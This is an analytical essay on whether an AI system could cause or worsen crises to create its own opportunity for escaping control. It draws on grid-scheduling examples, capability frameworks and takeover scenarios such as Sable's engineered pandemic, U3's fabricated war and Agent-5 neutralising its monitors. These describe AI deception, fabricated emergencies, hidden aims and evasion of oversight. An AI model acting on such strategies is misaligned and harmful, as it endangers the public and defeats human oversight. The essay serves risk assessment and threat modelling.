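# Manufactured crises and whether an AI could create its own window of opportunity

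## What do capability, affordances and opportunity mean?

A manufactured crisis is one that an actor causes, stages or invents to gain from how other people react. Historians and political scientists have studied the practice mostly in governments and armed groups. It is relevant to AI safety because researchers often judge whether an AI system could do great harm, or slip out of human control, by considering what it can do (its capability), what it has to act with (its affordances) and whether circumstances favour the attempt (its opportunity). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses the AI agents at work inside four large developers, similarly divides its evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

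Capability and affordances are facts about the system and its set-up. Opportunity seems to depend on outside circumstances, such as a war, a flood or a distracted night shift. That distinction is less clear if the system might be able to cause those circumstances, for example by starting a flood.

### A power grid and a storm

One example is an AI system that manages a power grid's maintenance schedule. Something close to it already exists. California's grid operator handles hundreds of planned outages every day, according to GovTech, as owners take lines and generators out of service for repair. Staff have to check how each requested outage would affect the reliability of the whole network. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes a trial in which AI agents read the requests, flag discrepancies, look up similar past outages and make recommendations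 to human operators. Maintenance is also where American utilities have gone furthest with AI, judging by an April 2026 Deloitte survey of executives at 60 utilities, reported by T&D World.

Now suppose a successor, the scheduler, that approves requests itself.

Its capability is what it knows how to do. To schedule well, it has to forecast demand, model how power reroutes when a line goes out, and work out which pieces of equipment must never be out at the same time. It can't learn the last of these without also learning which combinations of outages would black out a city, because those are the combinations it has to avoid.

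The scheduler's affordances are the access and authority people have given it: the outage database, the weather forecasts, a message channel to the repair crews, and the authority to approve outages. Without that authority, it would have the same information but would need a human to agree to every outage. If it were connected to the circuit breakers, it would no longer need the crews.

On a mild spring day, the grid has spare capacity. If the scheduler approved an outage that it should have refused, power would probably flow around the gap, an engineer might well query the odd entry, and someone would have time to call the crew back. In a storm, wind has brought down some lines, and operators have "derated" others, meaning that they have lowered the limit on how much power those lines may carry. The engineer who might have queried the entry has forty others to look at. The same approval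 could now set off a cascade of failures or go unnoticed. The scheduler and its connections are the same on both days. Real grids have this sort of margin. Walton (2025), in *Winter peak demand is rising faster than resource additions*, reported an industry forecast that every region of the North American grid should have enough supply for the expected winter peak, though several could struggle in extreme weather.

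A storm also changes what people will agree to. Managers who would never let the scheduler switch lines without sign-off might allow it for three days, because there is no time to approve each switch.

### What a system could do, and when

"Capability" is ambiguous, since a system may be able to do something in principle but unable to do it now. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, written by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at the London organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes these meanings.

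A system's *absolute capabilities* are all the behaviours it could show given any possible affordances, including ones it has no way of getting. For example, a trained system in cold storage cannot act as a chatbot because nobody has loaded it onto a running computer, and it can do nothing to change that. Acting as a chatbot is still one of its absolute capabilities.

An AI's *contextual capabilities* are what it can do now, given its affordances and surroundings. A model that could browse the web with an internet connection, but doesn't have one, is not contextually capable of browsing.

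An AI system's *reachable capabilities* are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its current situation. For example, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, might fail to add two six-digit numbers. With a web browser, it could go to a calculator site and get the sum right, so six-digit addition is a reachable capability but not a contextual one.

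Every contextual capability is also reachable, and every reachable capability is also absolute. Most of the safety interest is in capabilities that are reachable but not yet contextual. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system that can only exchange text with researchers through a single terminal. Its contextual capabilities are small, but if it is persuasive enough, it may talk the researchers into giving it internet access, so its reachable capabilities could be dangerously large. Similarly, the scheduler might have no outgoing email and ask an engineer for it, giving the sensible reason that crews need notices.

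This definition covers all the affordances that the system could eventually make available, by any route. Read literally, it includes powers that people would hand over only during an emergency, provided that the system could cause the emergency. Whether any system could do that is an empirical question.

### Affordances that last and openings that close

Sharkey and colleagues define a system's available affordances as its "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world". The definition includes both resources and opportunities, so an internet connection and a storm would both count as affordances.

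Later frameworks make finer distinctions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) keeps that definition of affordances but adds permissions, which are the actions a system has authority to take, and deployment context, which is where people use it and what for. For example, a system might have enough access to a social media site to read posts but lack permission to publish any. Permission to publish would also be useless until the system had access to the site. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar scheme of access, permissions and "criticality", which is the importance of the processes the system is involved in.

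These categories are useful for deciding how to deploy a system. They mostly describe arrangements that last until somebody changes them, so they don't fit temporary events such as storms well. It is easier to use "affordance" broadly, for any resource, tool, permission or channel through which a system can affect the world, and to use a separate word for temporary situations.

A *standing affordance* is one that the system holds continuously, such as network access or control of a process. An *opening*, or window of opportunity, is a temporary situation in which an action that would normally fail could succeed. The scheduler's database access lasts until someone withdraws it, whereas the opening created by the storm closes on its own once the wind drops and the crews catch up. The utility grants the database access, can record it in an inventory and can revoke it when it chooses, but has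 no such control over the storm. An auditor can list a system's standing affordances before it goes live, but can only guess how often openings will come and how wide they will be.

Some cases have features of both an affordance and an opportunity. The three-day emergency authority is an affordance because it is a permission, but it is as short-lived as the storm. It is simplest to call the storm the opportunity and the authority an affordance that the storm made obtainable. If everyone forgets to withdraw the authority afterwards, it becomes a standing affordance.

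Stix and colleagues describe a related concept, a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced system has, or could get for itself, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as a malfunction triggers one. They compare it to sitting on a powder keg. Because this state can last for years, it is more like a set of standing affordances than a window of opportunity.

### Exogenous and endogenous

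A variable is *exogenous* to an agent if nothing the agent does changes its probability, and *endogenous* if something the agent does would change it. Exogenous variables can still matter a lot to the agent. In *Learning Compact Models for Planning with Exogenous Processes* (2019), a paper on planning algorithms, the exogenous part of a situation affects both the agent's rewards and what happens next in the part the agent can influence, but that part never affects the exogenous part.

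Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, give the condition exactly. A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent that acts step by step: at each step there is a state, the agent picks an action, and the next state follows with some probability. Write *x* for the exogenous part of the state, *y* for the rest and *a* for the action. Then

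P(next *x*, next *y* | *x*, *y*, *a*) = P(next *y* | *x*, *y*, *a*) × P(next *x* | *x*).

The last term does not contain *a*, so the action has no direct effect on *x*. It does not contain *y* either, which rules out indirect effects, where the agent changes something it does control and that in turn affects *x*. With crises, the indirect effects are the worrying ones.

Their examples show how much the label depends on the details. A dam operator decides how much water to release but doesn't control the rain, so the water level is endogenous and the inflow exogenous. However, net inflow includes evaporation, which depends on the water's surface area and hence on the level the operator has chosen. Treating net inflow as exogenous is therefore safe only for reservoirs with nearly vertical walls and little evaporation. They also treat share prices as independent of what a retail investor does.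 A fund that sells a large part of a company's stock in one morning pushes the price down, so the same price is exogenous to the retail investor and endogenous to the fund.

Treating something as exogenous greatly simplifies a problem. The algorithms that Maran and colleagues propose can learn how *x* behaves from observation alone, without experimenting with actions, because *x* unfolds in the same way whatever the agent does. An *external opening* is one whose occurrence does not depend on the agent that uses it, so the agent can likewise watch for it and be ready. A *made opening* is one that the agent brought about or made more likely.

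"More likely" is a deliberately low bar. If the scheduler's decisions raised the yearly chance of a major blackout from two per cent to three, the blackout would be endogenous to the scheduler, even though it would probably not happen in any given year. Foreseeing an event does not make it endogenous. A scheduler that saw a storm coming days before anyone else could prepare for it better than anyone else, but the storm would still be external.

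The situation that matters is one in which the grid has no slack and the engineers are swamped. It depends on the storm, which the scheduler doesn't control, and on how much equipment was already out of service when the storm arrived, which the scheduler decides.

### Using, worsening and causing a crisis

An agent can use, worsen or cause a crisis. The scheduler *uses* a storm if it waits for one to push through an approval that would have failed on a calm day. It *worsens* the storm's effects if it has put off repairs all autumn, so that ordinary winter weather does unusually severe damage. It *causes* a crisis if it takes the wrong combination of lines out of service in good weather.

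An agent that only uses existing trouble relies on an external opening, but one that makes the trouble even somewhat worse is already making openings, because it makes them more likely. Bad weather was coming anyway, but without the agent it would not have overwhelmed the control room, or would have been less likely to. Causing a crisis intuitively seems a bigger step than worsening one, but in terms of probability the line between external and made openings falls earlier, between using a crisis and worsening it.

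Causing a crisis rarely means causing everything that led to it. Lebow (2020) recounts in *Between Peace and War* that students of war since Thucydides have distinguished a war's underlying causes, such as long hostility between states, from the immediate crisis that triggers it. Someone can supply the trigger without having created the hostility. Thucydides thought the underlying causes were what really mattered, and if a war was coming anyway, the trigger may have determined little more than the date. But the date may matter a lot to an agent that needs a window of opportunity, because whoever chooses it can prepare for it.

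Manufactured crises come in several overlapping forms. A *provocation* is an act meant to make others react in a way that serves the provoker. The political scientists Kydd and Walter describe a version in which terrorists try to goad a government into indiscriminate violence, which drives the population to the terrorists' side. A *fabricated emergency* is a false report or evidence of a danger that does not exist, such as invented temperature readings from a transformer that is working normally. A *false flag* is a real or staged act done so that someone else takes the blame. For example, the scheduler trips a line and leaves traces that point to foreign hackers.

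All of them work through other people's reactions, so the target can affect the outcome. David Fromkin made this point about terrorism in a 1975 essay that Parker quotes: "its fate is in your hands and not in theirs". A government defeats the provocation if it doesn't overreact.

The scheduler needs control over equipment to black out a city, but it can fabricate an emergency with only a channel that people believe. A system that reports on the state of the grid has such a channel by design. Checking a fabricated report afterwards may be hard. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

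An agent can be better or worse at provoking people, faking evidence and shifting blame. It is therefore a problem to treat opportunity, capability and affordances as independent of one another, much as Sharkey and colleagues treat absolute capabilities and affordances as "orthogonal". If capability raises the chance of an opening, opportunity is not a separate factor, and anyone who estimates it separately attributes part of the system's ability to luck. Does capability raise that chance, and if so, by how much?

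## Do arguments about AI risk treat the opening as external or as made by the AI?

Some arguments treat the opening as external, some treat it as made by the AI, and some do both within a few paragraphs. In general essays about how AI might cause a catastrophe, the crisis has often been external. In stories that follow one AI system step by step, the AI is more likely to cause the crisis, perhaps because a writer who has to say what happens next can't leave it to luck. The difference matters because some common inferences about when AI would be dangerous hold only if crises are external.

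### Waiting for a crisis

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is the clearest case of an external opening. Christiano wrote it to replace the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. In the second half of the essay, training produces some systems that seek influence. Doing a job well is a good way to gain influence, so these systems perform well in training and look just like systems that simply do the job, which makes them hard to weed out. For a long time they run useful services, make money for their owners and give sensible advice. Now and then one fails badly, and people deal with the damage.

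Meanwhile, people hand over more and more work to automated systems. Eventually society could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many of these systems fail together. Christiano thinks the influence-seekers would then stop behaving as intended, because they would have more to gain from controlling what comes after a catastrophe than from cooperating with existing institutions.

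He expects the catastrophe "during some period of heightened vulnerability", such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. One reason is that a crisis lowers a society's ability to recover. If dependence on automation rises slowly over the years, while the ability to recover drops sharply in every crisis and then returns to normal, the society will probably first become unable to recover during a crisis. For example, a utility that relied on an AI scheduler and employed fewer engineers each year would lose the ability to manage a storm without the scheduler long before it lost the ability to manage a mild day without it.

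The other reason is that crises produce shocks. A shock makes a few automated systems fail, and their failures make the disturbance bigger, which pushes more systems outside the conditions they were trained in. The cycle then repeats, and frightened people add mistakes of their own.

This argument doesn't require an AI to start the war or launch the cyberattack, but the opening is still partly the AI's doing. Once the first systems go wrong, they make the crisis worse and so help create an opening, whether or not they planned to. A cyberattack, unlike an earthquake, is also something a capable AI system might be able to carry out.

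Christiano says the catastrophe would "probably" come in a crisis, but his account doesn't require one. He also describes a bloodless version in which the vulnerability is permanent and no war is needed. Military leaders give an order one day and find that the automated institutions below them ignore it. They panic and try to respond, but the response runs into the same problem.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, applies a similar idea to existential risks in general, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the subject of 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he calls great-power war a "risk factor" because it would make other dangers worse, though it might not destroy humanity by itself. Ord measures a risk factor by how much of the century's existential risk would disappear without it. For great-power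 war, he guesses about a tenth.

The subtraction is easy to interpret if wars start for reasons unrelated to AI and then make AI systems or engineered diseases more damaging. It is harder to interpret if an AI system could start a war, because some of the risk that Ord counts under war would then be risk from AI. Diplomats who resolved every ordinary cause of war would remove less than the full tenth, since an AI might still provoke one. Even if they ruled out war altogether, the AI might be able to cause a different crisis.

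Some later work still includes external openings. *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), a personal essay by a member of Apollo Research, starts from a version of Christiano's picture in which the AIs scheme more, then moves towards a picture of general disorder. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an AI that hides its aims until it has enough power to pursue them despite human resistance, then times its attacks for when people would find it hardest to coordinate. That timing suggests an external opening, but the attacks also cripple communication networks, which would itself make it hard for people to coordinate.

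### One AI's attempt as another's opening

People often say that humanity has to get AI alignment right on the "first critical try". Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) ties this phrase to the first time that AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that they would succeed in taking over if they tried. From then on, people's safety depends on whether the AIs choose to try.

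He distinguishes four versions. With a *unilateral* advantage, a single AI could take over without help from other AIs. With a *coordination* advantage, a group of AIs is able to coordinate and could take over by doing so. With a *short-term correlation* advantage, people would lose control if enough AIs sought power within a short period without cooperating. With a *long-term correlation* advantage, the same would happen even if those attempts were spread over a long period.

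The length of the period matters because people can repair the damage between incidents. If one AI escapes from its developer and another escapes in a different country six months later, people may have dealt with the first by then, but they may not have if the escapes are a few days apart.

Carlsmith gives an external event as one reason AIs that aren't in contact might all act in the same few days. A war, a natural disaster or some other breakdown of order could make grabbing power more likely to succeed, and so more attractive, for many AIs at once.

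His other answer is that one AI's attempt could set off the rest. The attempt might cause the same sort of vulnerability as a war. It might also make waiting less attractive to the other AIs, because they would be in a worse position if people caught and corrected the first one. Or they might join in, expecting a share of the gains if the rebellion succeeded. All of this could happen even if the AIs had not communicated beforehand and the first AI had not meant to start anything larger.

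Whether the opening is external therefore depends on which AI is in question. If one AI caused a crisis, it would have made its own opening, but the opening would be external for the others. An assessor who examined a hundred systems one at a time might correctly find that ninety-nine of them couldn't cause a crisis. That finding wouldn't be very reassuring if the hundredth could, because a crisis it caused would give all of them the opening.

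Carlsmith thinks that keeping AIs from communicating could help prevent coordination, at least among systems that are only somewhat superhuman. It would do less to prevent correlated attempts, because a war or a visible AI rebellion is a public signal that AIs could act on without a private channel.

If an AI can create its own opening, the first critical try could also come earlier. Suppose an AI could take over only during a war. If it has to wait for one, it gains its decisive strategic advantage when the war starts. If it could start the war itself, it already has that advantage in peacetime, because being able to take over "if it tried" can include starting the war. The first critical try would then come without any visible change in the world.

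### Vulnerability without a crisis

Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" that sounds like Christiano's period of heightened vulnerability. But their version depends on what an AI has or could get, and has little to do with wars or disasters.

Stix and colleagues think either people or AI systems could bring this state about. People might do it by giving an advanced system broad permissions in an important setting, because they misunderstand the risks, accept them to benefit from the system's capabilities, or need to keep up with competitors. AI systems might do it by circumventing their limits, for instance by exploiting security flaws to reach resources they weren't meant to have. Stix and colleagues also think it plausible that future systems could persuade or compel people to grant more permissions.

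The malfunction that triggers the loss of control doesn't need an outside crisis. It could be misalignment, where the system's goals differ from what people intended, or a "pure malfunction", where the system goes wrong for some other reason. One example of a pure malfunction is an odd string of characters that led some older OpenAI models to explain a completely different word.

This seems right for pure malfunctions, since an unplanned fault can occur at any time. It is less clear for misalignment. Stix and colleagues compare this state to a powder keg, but a misaligned system, unlike a powder keg, might wait until it can do the most damage. They allow for something like this with the idea of "suspended" loss of control, which is going to happen but hasn't yet. One of their examples is a system that is still accumulating resources. If such a system is also waiting for a favourable moment,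 it matters again whether it can create that moment itself or has to wait for outside events to provide it.

They add that the risk changes whenever a system's capabilities, permissions or surroundings change, and conclude that "every deployment is a roll of the dice". A war would change a system's surroundings. A system that could alter its own surroundings would have some control over how often such changes happened.

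### Three stories of takeover

Three stories from 2025 follow AI systems through to a takeover. They aren't evidence that any of the events in them would happen, but a story has to include what the AI lacked and how it got it, details that can stay vague in a general essay.

#### Sable

The first story comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, an AI called Sable already controls a stolen copy of itself before the crisis begins. The copy runs unwatched on 2,000 specialised chips and directs other copies working inside large companies. Sable has also secretly designed the small version that its developer releases to the public, and it has money, human helpers and some access to biological laboratories.

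People in Sable's world won't yet let AI run nearly everything. Sable can't yet make itself much more intelligent, because further training might change its goals. Military laboratories are developing possible rivals on networks that it can't reach. It can't simply get rid of people, because it still depends on them to maintain its data centres.

Sable's solution is to start a pandemic with a disease that begins like a cold and causes cancers about a month later. Existing drugs are scarce and don't treat every type, so people devote every suitable chip in the world to running the public version of Sable, which designs a cure for each patient. After six months, a tenth of the world's population has died, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book, notes that Sable releases the disease knowing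 people will turn to it for the cure.

The plot works only if patients and governments trust an AI with medical treatment, which is easy to believe, and nobody discovers that an AI was behind the disease. In the story, the authorities arrest a researcher who says he was trying to make a beneficial virus.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds this hard to accept. The plague lasts for years, and intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers. Nobody suspects an autonomous AI, even though the world has had time to get used to very capable ones. Kraus also points out that people could make each of Sable's steps harder by improving security at AI companies and biological laboratories, and by using other AI models to watch for signs of malice.

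The point about suspicion is particularly damaging to this plot. Better security would make the crisis harder to cause, but if people knew that Sable had caused it, few would let Sable treat them, and the crisis would no longer give Sable what it lacked.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on the pandemic. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's website, they explain that they wanted the scenario to be especially slow and comprehensible. The developer could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have gone straight to superintelligence. If they are right, a sufficiently capable AI needs no opening of either kind, and openings matter for less capable systems that could use one and would need it to succeed.

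That group might include systems quite like current ones. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a video version of the story replaced some of Sable's more exotic abilities with features closer to those of existing language models. The video's makers argue that a risky scenario doesn't necessarily need major breakthroughs in design.

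#### U3

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Clymer, is a story about an AI called U3. Clymer describes it as a nightmare and not a prediction. U3 has secretly taken control of its developer's data centres and spread to those of several governments. It can watch American and Chinese intelligence agencies and tamper with what they see, and it is developing biological weapons.

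U3's opponents are not yet weak enough, because armed forces that survived a biological attack could destroy U3's new industrial bases before the bases had grown. U3 expects to win such a fight anyway, but it can improve its odds by getting the United States and China to use up their weapons on each other first.

The AI fabricates an emergency for each side. It convinces American intelligence that China will invade Taiwan in three months, and Chinese leaders that the United States is planning to attack their AI supply chain. A false order then leads an American warship to fire on a Chinese base, and the two countries go to war.

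This works only if many people react in ways that help U3. Chinese leaders believe the warning partly because American forces are building up in the Pacific, apparently in response to U3's earlier deception about Taiwan. The American president didn't order the strike but doesn't want to admit a mistake to voters, and thinks war was likely anyway. Congress quickly authorises force. U3 triggers the conflict, but it relies on a rivalry that predates it.

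The plan only partly succeeds. Within two weeks the two countries have fired most of their conventional long-range missiles. U3 also hoped for a full nuclear war, but that looks less and less likely because officials are suspicious about how the fighting began. Clymer writes, "Even AI superintelligence cannot dictate the course of history." So although Clymer's manufactured crisis is the most elaborate of the three, Clymer doesn't assume that an AI could control one once it had started.

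#### Agent-5

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, has two endings. In the darker one, an AI called Agent-5 considers manufacturing a crisis but decides against it. By December 2027, it has largely neutralised the systems that monitor it, and the most powerful people in the American government spend hours a day asking for its advice. There is already so much disruption that Agent-5 could turn it into a crisis and use that as a pretext for a coup. But a coup would be risky because people could probably still switch Agent-5 off.

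American leaders feared losing an AI race to China before Agent-5 existed, and Agent-5 gets its opening by using and worsening that fear. It persuades the military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. American commanders set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The plot depends on generals, politicians and an oversight committee being more worried about losing the race than about their own AI. It doesn't require public panic, and each concession looks reasonable to the people making it.

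The takeover itself comes in 2030, when there is no crisis. Most diseases have cures, poverty has ended and the world is more stable than ever. The AI that replaced Agent-5 has waited because waiting made success more certain. This is close to the version of Christiano's argument in which the takeover is bloodless, but here the AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

### Would an AI be able to do this, and would it try?

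AI Impacts, a research group, objects to stories in which an AI takes over by setting off a long chain of human reactions. It argues that such plans require impossible predictions, because small uncertainties grow at each step until no intelligence could tell where the chain would lead. The group adds that few people would change their minds about AI risk because of this objection.

The objection applies to U3's war, which depends on the actions of an assistant, an informant, intelligence analysts, a naval officer, a president and a legislature. However, U3 plants false evidence over several weeks while watching how both governments respond, so it can correct its mistakes as it goes. That takes much less foresight than setting everything up in advance. Sable's task is even easier, because it only has to predict that people with cancer will want treatment. The objection is strongest where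 the AI needs one particular outcome, such as a nuclear war, and weakest where almost any large crisis would do.

An AI that could create an opening might not try to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that resources and freedom of action could be useful for many different objectives. But it argues that whether a system would seek them depends on the system and the constraints on it, and that capable AIs need not all seek power. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI able to cause a crisis would do so. It doesn't favour external openings, though, because an AI would also have to seek influence to exploit a crisis it didn't cause, as Christiano's argument assumes.

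*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, gives more support to the view that the opening is external. It imagines that the leading American company has two strong competitors, each only a month behind. In *AI 2027*, a committee votes six to four to keep using an AI that some of its developer's researchers distrust, partly because the Chinese competitor is two months behind. A company with a lead of one month would presumably find it even harder to stop and investigate. Competition like this makes people less careful without an AI having to create the pressure.

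### Inferences that need external openings

If openings are external, calm periods are fairly safe, because an AI that depends on a war or disaster must wait for one or fail. If the AI can cause the crisis itself, calm means only that it hasn't done so yet. It may lack the ability or the inclination, or it may not be ready, as U3 isn't until its weapons are nearly finished. Even on Christiano's account, calm can be a problem, because people who are good at stopping small failures may never see the medium-sized ones that would warn them about a large one. Calm still helps somewhat, since it gives people time to notice problems and attention to spare for them. Agent-5 also doesn't attempt a coup while people can still switch it off, but in that case their ability to respond protects them, and they could lose it without any sign of trouble.

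If the opening has to come from outside, forecasters could also use the frequency of crises to estimate when the danger will come. Suppose that wars and disasters of the right size occur at random, about once every twenty years. An AI that needed one would have to wait twenty years on average, however capable it was. If the AI can make its own opening, the wait depends on how soon it becomes able to do so and when acting would suit it, rather than on how often crises have happened in the past. The timing would also be worse than random, because the crisis would tend to come when the AI was ready and its overseers were not.

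The inference that matters most for risk estimates is that capability, affordances and opportunity can be multiplied together as separate factors. Write *C* for the AI being capable enough, *A* for its having the necessary affordances and *O* for an opening occurring. The probability of all three is

P(*C* and *A* and *O*) = P(*C*) × P(*A* | *C*) × P(*O* | *C*, *A*).

This is always true. The last term is the probability of an opening *given* that a capable AI with those affordances exists. An estimator who instead uses the frequency of wars and disasters has replaced P(*O* | *C*, *A*) with P(*O*). This doesn't change the result if openings are just as likely whether or not such an AI exists.

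The assumption may not hold even for external openings. An arms race, for example, could make AI more capable and war more likely at the same time, without any AI causing the war. But openings created by the AI violate the assumption directly, because the AI's own abilities raise the last term. The size of the error depends on the numbers and on how much control a capable agent has over crises. The error will usually be an underestimate, and it will be largest for the most capable systems.

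## Is opportunity ever independent of the agent who uses it?

An opportunity is always an opportunity for somebody to do something, so in one sense it depends on the agent. A storm is an opportunity for the power grid's scheduler only because of what the scheduler could do during a storm. But the scheduler doesn't cause the storm, so in another sense the opportunity is independent of the scheduler. Philosophers, criminologists and sociologists have all dealt with this ambiguity, and their arguments help clarify what people mean when they treat an AI's capability and its opportunities as separate.

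### Being able to and having the chance to

According to Kittle's *On General and Non-General Abilities* (2022), the philosopher J. L. Austin noticed that people use "can" in three ways. "She can" may mean that she has the ability, whether or not she has the opportunity to use it, that she has the opportunity, whether or not she has the ability, or that she has both and, in Austin's words, "really actually fully can here and now". Kittle points out that "able" is just as ambiguous. A British citizen is able to apply for a British passport, in the sense that the rules allow it, even if she couldn't fill in the form.

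The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of two trained tennis players. One stands at the service line with a ball and racquet, and the other is miles from any court and has neither. Both have the *general ability* to serve, but only the first has the *specific ability*. Honoré's *Can and Can't* (1964) drew an early version of this distinction, and Anthony Kenny was among the philosophers who later discussed Austin's version sympathetically.

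The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin draws a related distinction between *narrow* abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal make-up, and *wide* abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. A developer can easily copy an AI model, leave one copy on a disconnected computer and give the other access to a company's email account. Because the copies are identical, they have the same narrow abilities, but their wide abilities are very different.

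This makes ability and opportunity look separate, and some philosophers do think that a specific ability is just a general ability plus an opportunity. Others define a general ability as having the specific ability in a certain range of circumstances, so they can't say what a general ability is without mentioning the circumstances in which the agent could use it.

Kittle thinks the definition of every general ability includes circumstances. In one of his examples, Marvin can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to one particular song, whereas Margot can do it with any music but not in silence. "Able to memorise a pack of cards" is therefore too vague to describe either of them without the circumstances. Kittle calls these the ability's *definitional circumstances*, and an opportunity is any actual set of circumstances that matches them. Marvin has an opportunity when his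 song comes on the radio, and Margot has one when any music does.

What counts as an opportunity therefore depends on the ability in question. Whether the opportunity occurs is a separate matter, since Marvin's memory has no effect on what the radio station plays.

Margot will also get more opportunities than Marvin, although neither of them controls the radio. Similarly, if a weak scheduler could get a bad approval past the engineers only during a hurricane, and a stronger one could do it during an ordinary gale, the stronger one would have more opportunities without affecting the weather. Opportunity can therefore increase with capability even if the agent never creates any opportunities itself.

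### Is making an opportunity an ability?

Marvin could also put the song on himself. Working a record player is an ability like any other, so an agent can have the ability to create an opportunity. But this ability is different from the one that the opportunity lets the agent use.

In another of Kittle's examples, one person can create an opportunity that only someone else can use. Someone with a grudge against a tennis champion plans to kidnap her, anaesthetise her, hobble her and then make her play a match. The kidnapper has never played tennis and couldn't beat her even in that state, so he has to find a mediocre player who could beat her but couldn't create the opportunity.

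An agent with both abilities might be able to do in two steps what it could not do in one, but that doesn't mean it can do the whole thing now. Making an opening also requires an opportunity. The kidnapper, for example, needs to catch the champion without her bodyguards. Perhaps he could arrange that too, by sending the bodyguards a false message, but then he needs a way to send it. The plan eventually traces back either to something the agent can already do or to something it has to wait for. If it has to wait, the plan still depends on an external opening, though perhaps a much more common one than the original.

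Creating a crisis can also stop an AI from exploiting it. A scheduler that blacked out a city to create confusion might cut power to the data centre it was running on.

Control also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Alfred Mele's distinction between *simple* and *intentional* abilities. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, but no control over the result. An intentional ability requires some degree of control. An agent that causes a crisis by accident has shown only a simple ability to cause one. To plan around a crisis, it would need to be able to cause roughly the right kind at roughly the right time. A manufactured crisis is deliberate, so it requires at least some intentional ability, while a made opening requires only simple ability because the term covers anything the agent made more likely.

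### The equipped burglar

Criminologists have met the same problem in practice. Situational crime prevention tries to reduce crime by changing places and objects, for example with better locks or street lighting, so its practitioners naturally think of opportunity as a feature of the place. In *Going Equipped* (2000), Paul Ekblom and Nick Tilley argued that opportunity also depends on the offender's resources. Their title comes from the English offence of carrying tools for burglary or theft.

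A car with keyless entry, parked outside its owner's house, is a poor opportunity for a thief with a coat hanger but a good one for a thief with a device that relays the signal from the key indoors. If these devices became cheap, there would be many more opportunities for theft on the same street, even if no car had moved, and any earlier survey of the street would have to be redone. Similarly, a list of the moments when a grid is vulnerable to today's scheduler might be out of date as soon as the utility upgrades the scheduler.

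Resources can also change the situation itself. A burglar who needs an empty house can wait for the owners to go on holiday, or can phone them, pretend to be calling from a hospital and say that a relative has had an accident. The phone call creates an opportunity that would not otherwise have existed, whereas a relay device lets an offender use more of the situations that already exist. In both cases, the offender's opportunities depend on the offender.

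### Political opportunities

Sociologists and political scientists have argued about this longest, because many of them explain protest movements by the "political opportunities" available at the time. Peter Eisinger was the first to use the idea explicitly, in 1973, according to *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer, 2004). Eisinger wanted to know why some American cities had riots in the late 1960s and others didn't. He found that riots were most likely where city government was partly open to citizens and partly closed. Very open governments gave people easier ways to complain, and very closed ones repressed or discouraged them.

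Some political opportunities come from far outside a movement. *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement* (McAdam, 1999) gives an example. Franklin Roosevelt won the 1936 election by an enormous margin, with the support of most black voters, but he stayed silent on race throughout his presidency and wouldn't back laws against lynching. Harry Truman was much weaker politically and risked losing the white South, yet he set up a committee on civil rights and, in 1948, ordered the gradual desegregation of the armed forces. McAdam attributes the difference to the Cold War, which had begun in the meantime and had made America's treatment of its black citizens an international problem. Civil rights activists hadn't started the Cold War, but they could make use of it.

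Movements also change the politics around them. In a 1994 book, the political scientist Sidney Tarrow argued that political opportunities draw people into movements, and that the movements then open up further opportunities. Meyer describes the Civil Rights Act of 1964 as a direct response to the civil rights movement. The Act gave some activists access to official institutions, which divided organisations whose members disagreed about how useful the access was. By then, the movement was partly responding to conditions it had helped create.

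Almost anything could count as a political opportunity. Gamson and Meyer (1996) warned in *Framing political opportunity* that the concept was becoming a "sponge" for institutions, culture, crises, alliances and policy changes, and that "used to explain so much, it may ultimately explain nothing at all."

Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, turned this worry into a dilemma. If a political opportunity is anything that affects people's chance to act together, then movements need opportunities by definition, because a movement consists of people acting together. If the term covers only a short list of conditions, the theory is no longer true by definition, but it is often wrong. McAdam had proposed four such conditions: how open the political system is, how stable elite alliances are, whether a movement has elite allies, and how able and inclined the state is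 to repress it. Yet the gay rights movement took off after the Stonewall riot of June 1969, a few months after Richard Nixon became president, when McAdam himself thought conditions for the movement had become worse. In Central America, indiscriminate state violence at first brought more people into the opposition.

Theories of AI takeover face the same dilemma. If an "opportunity" is whatever an AI's attempt needed in order to succeed, then by definition no attempt succeeds without one. If the word covers only wars, disasters and the like, then the claim that an AI needs an opportunity could be false. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AI takes over when the world is peaceful and rich.

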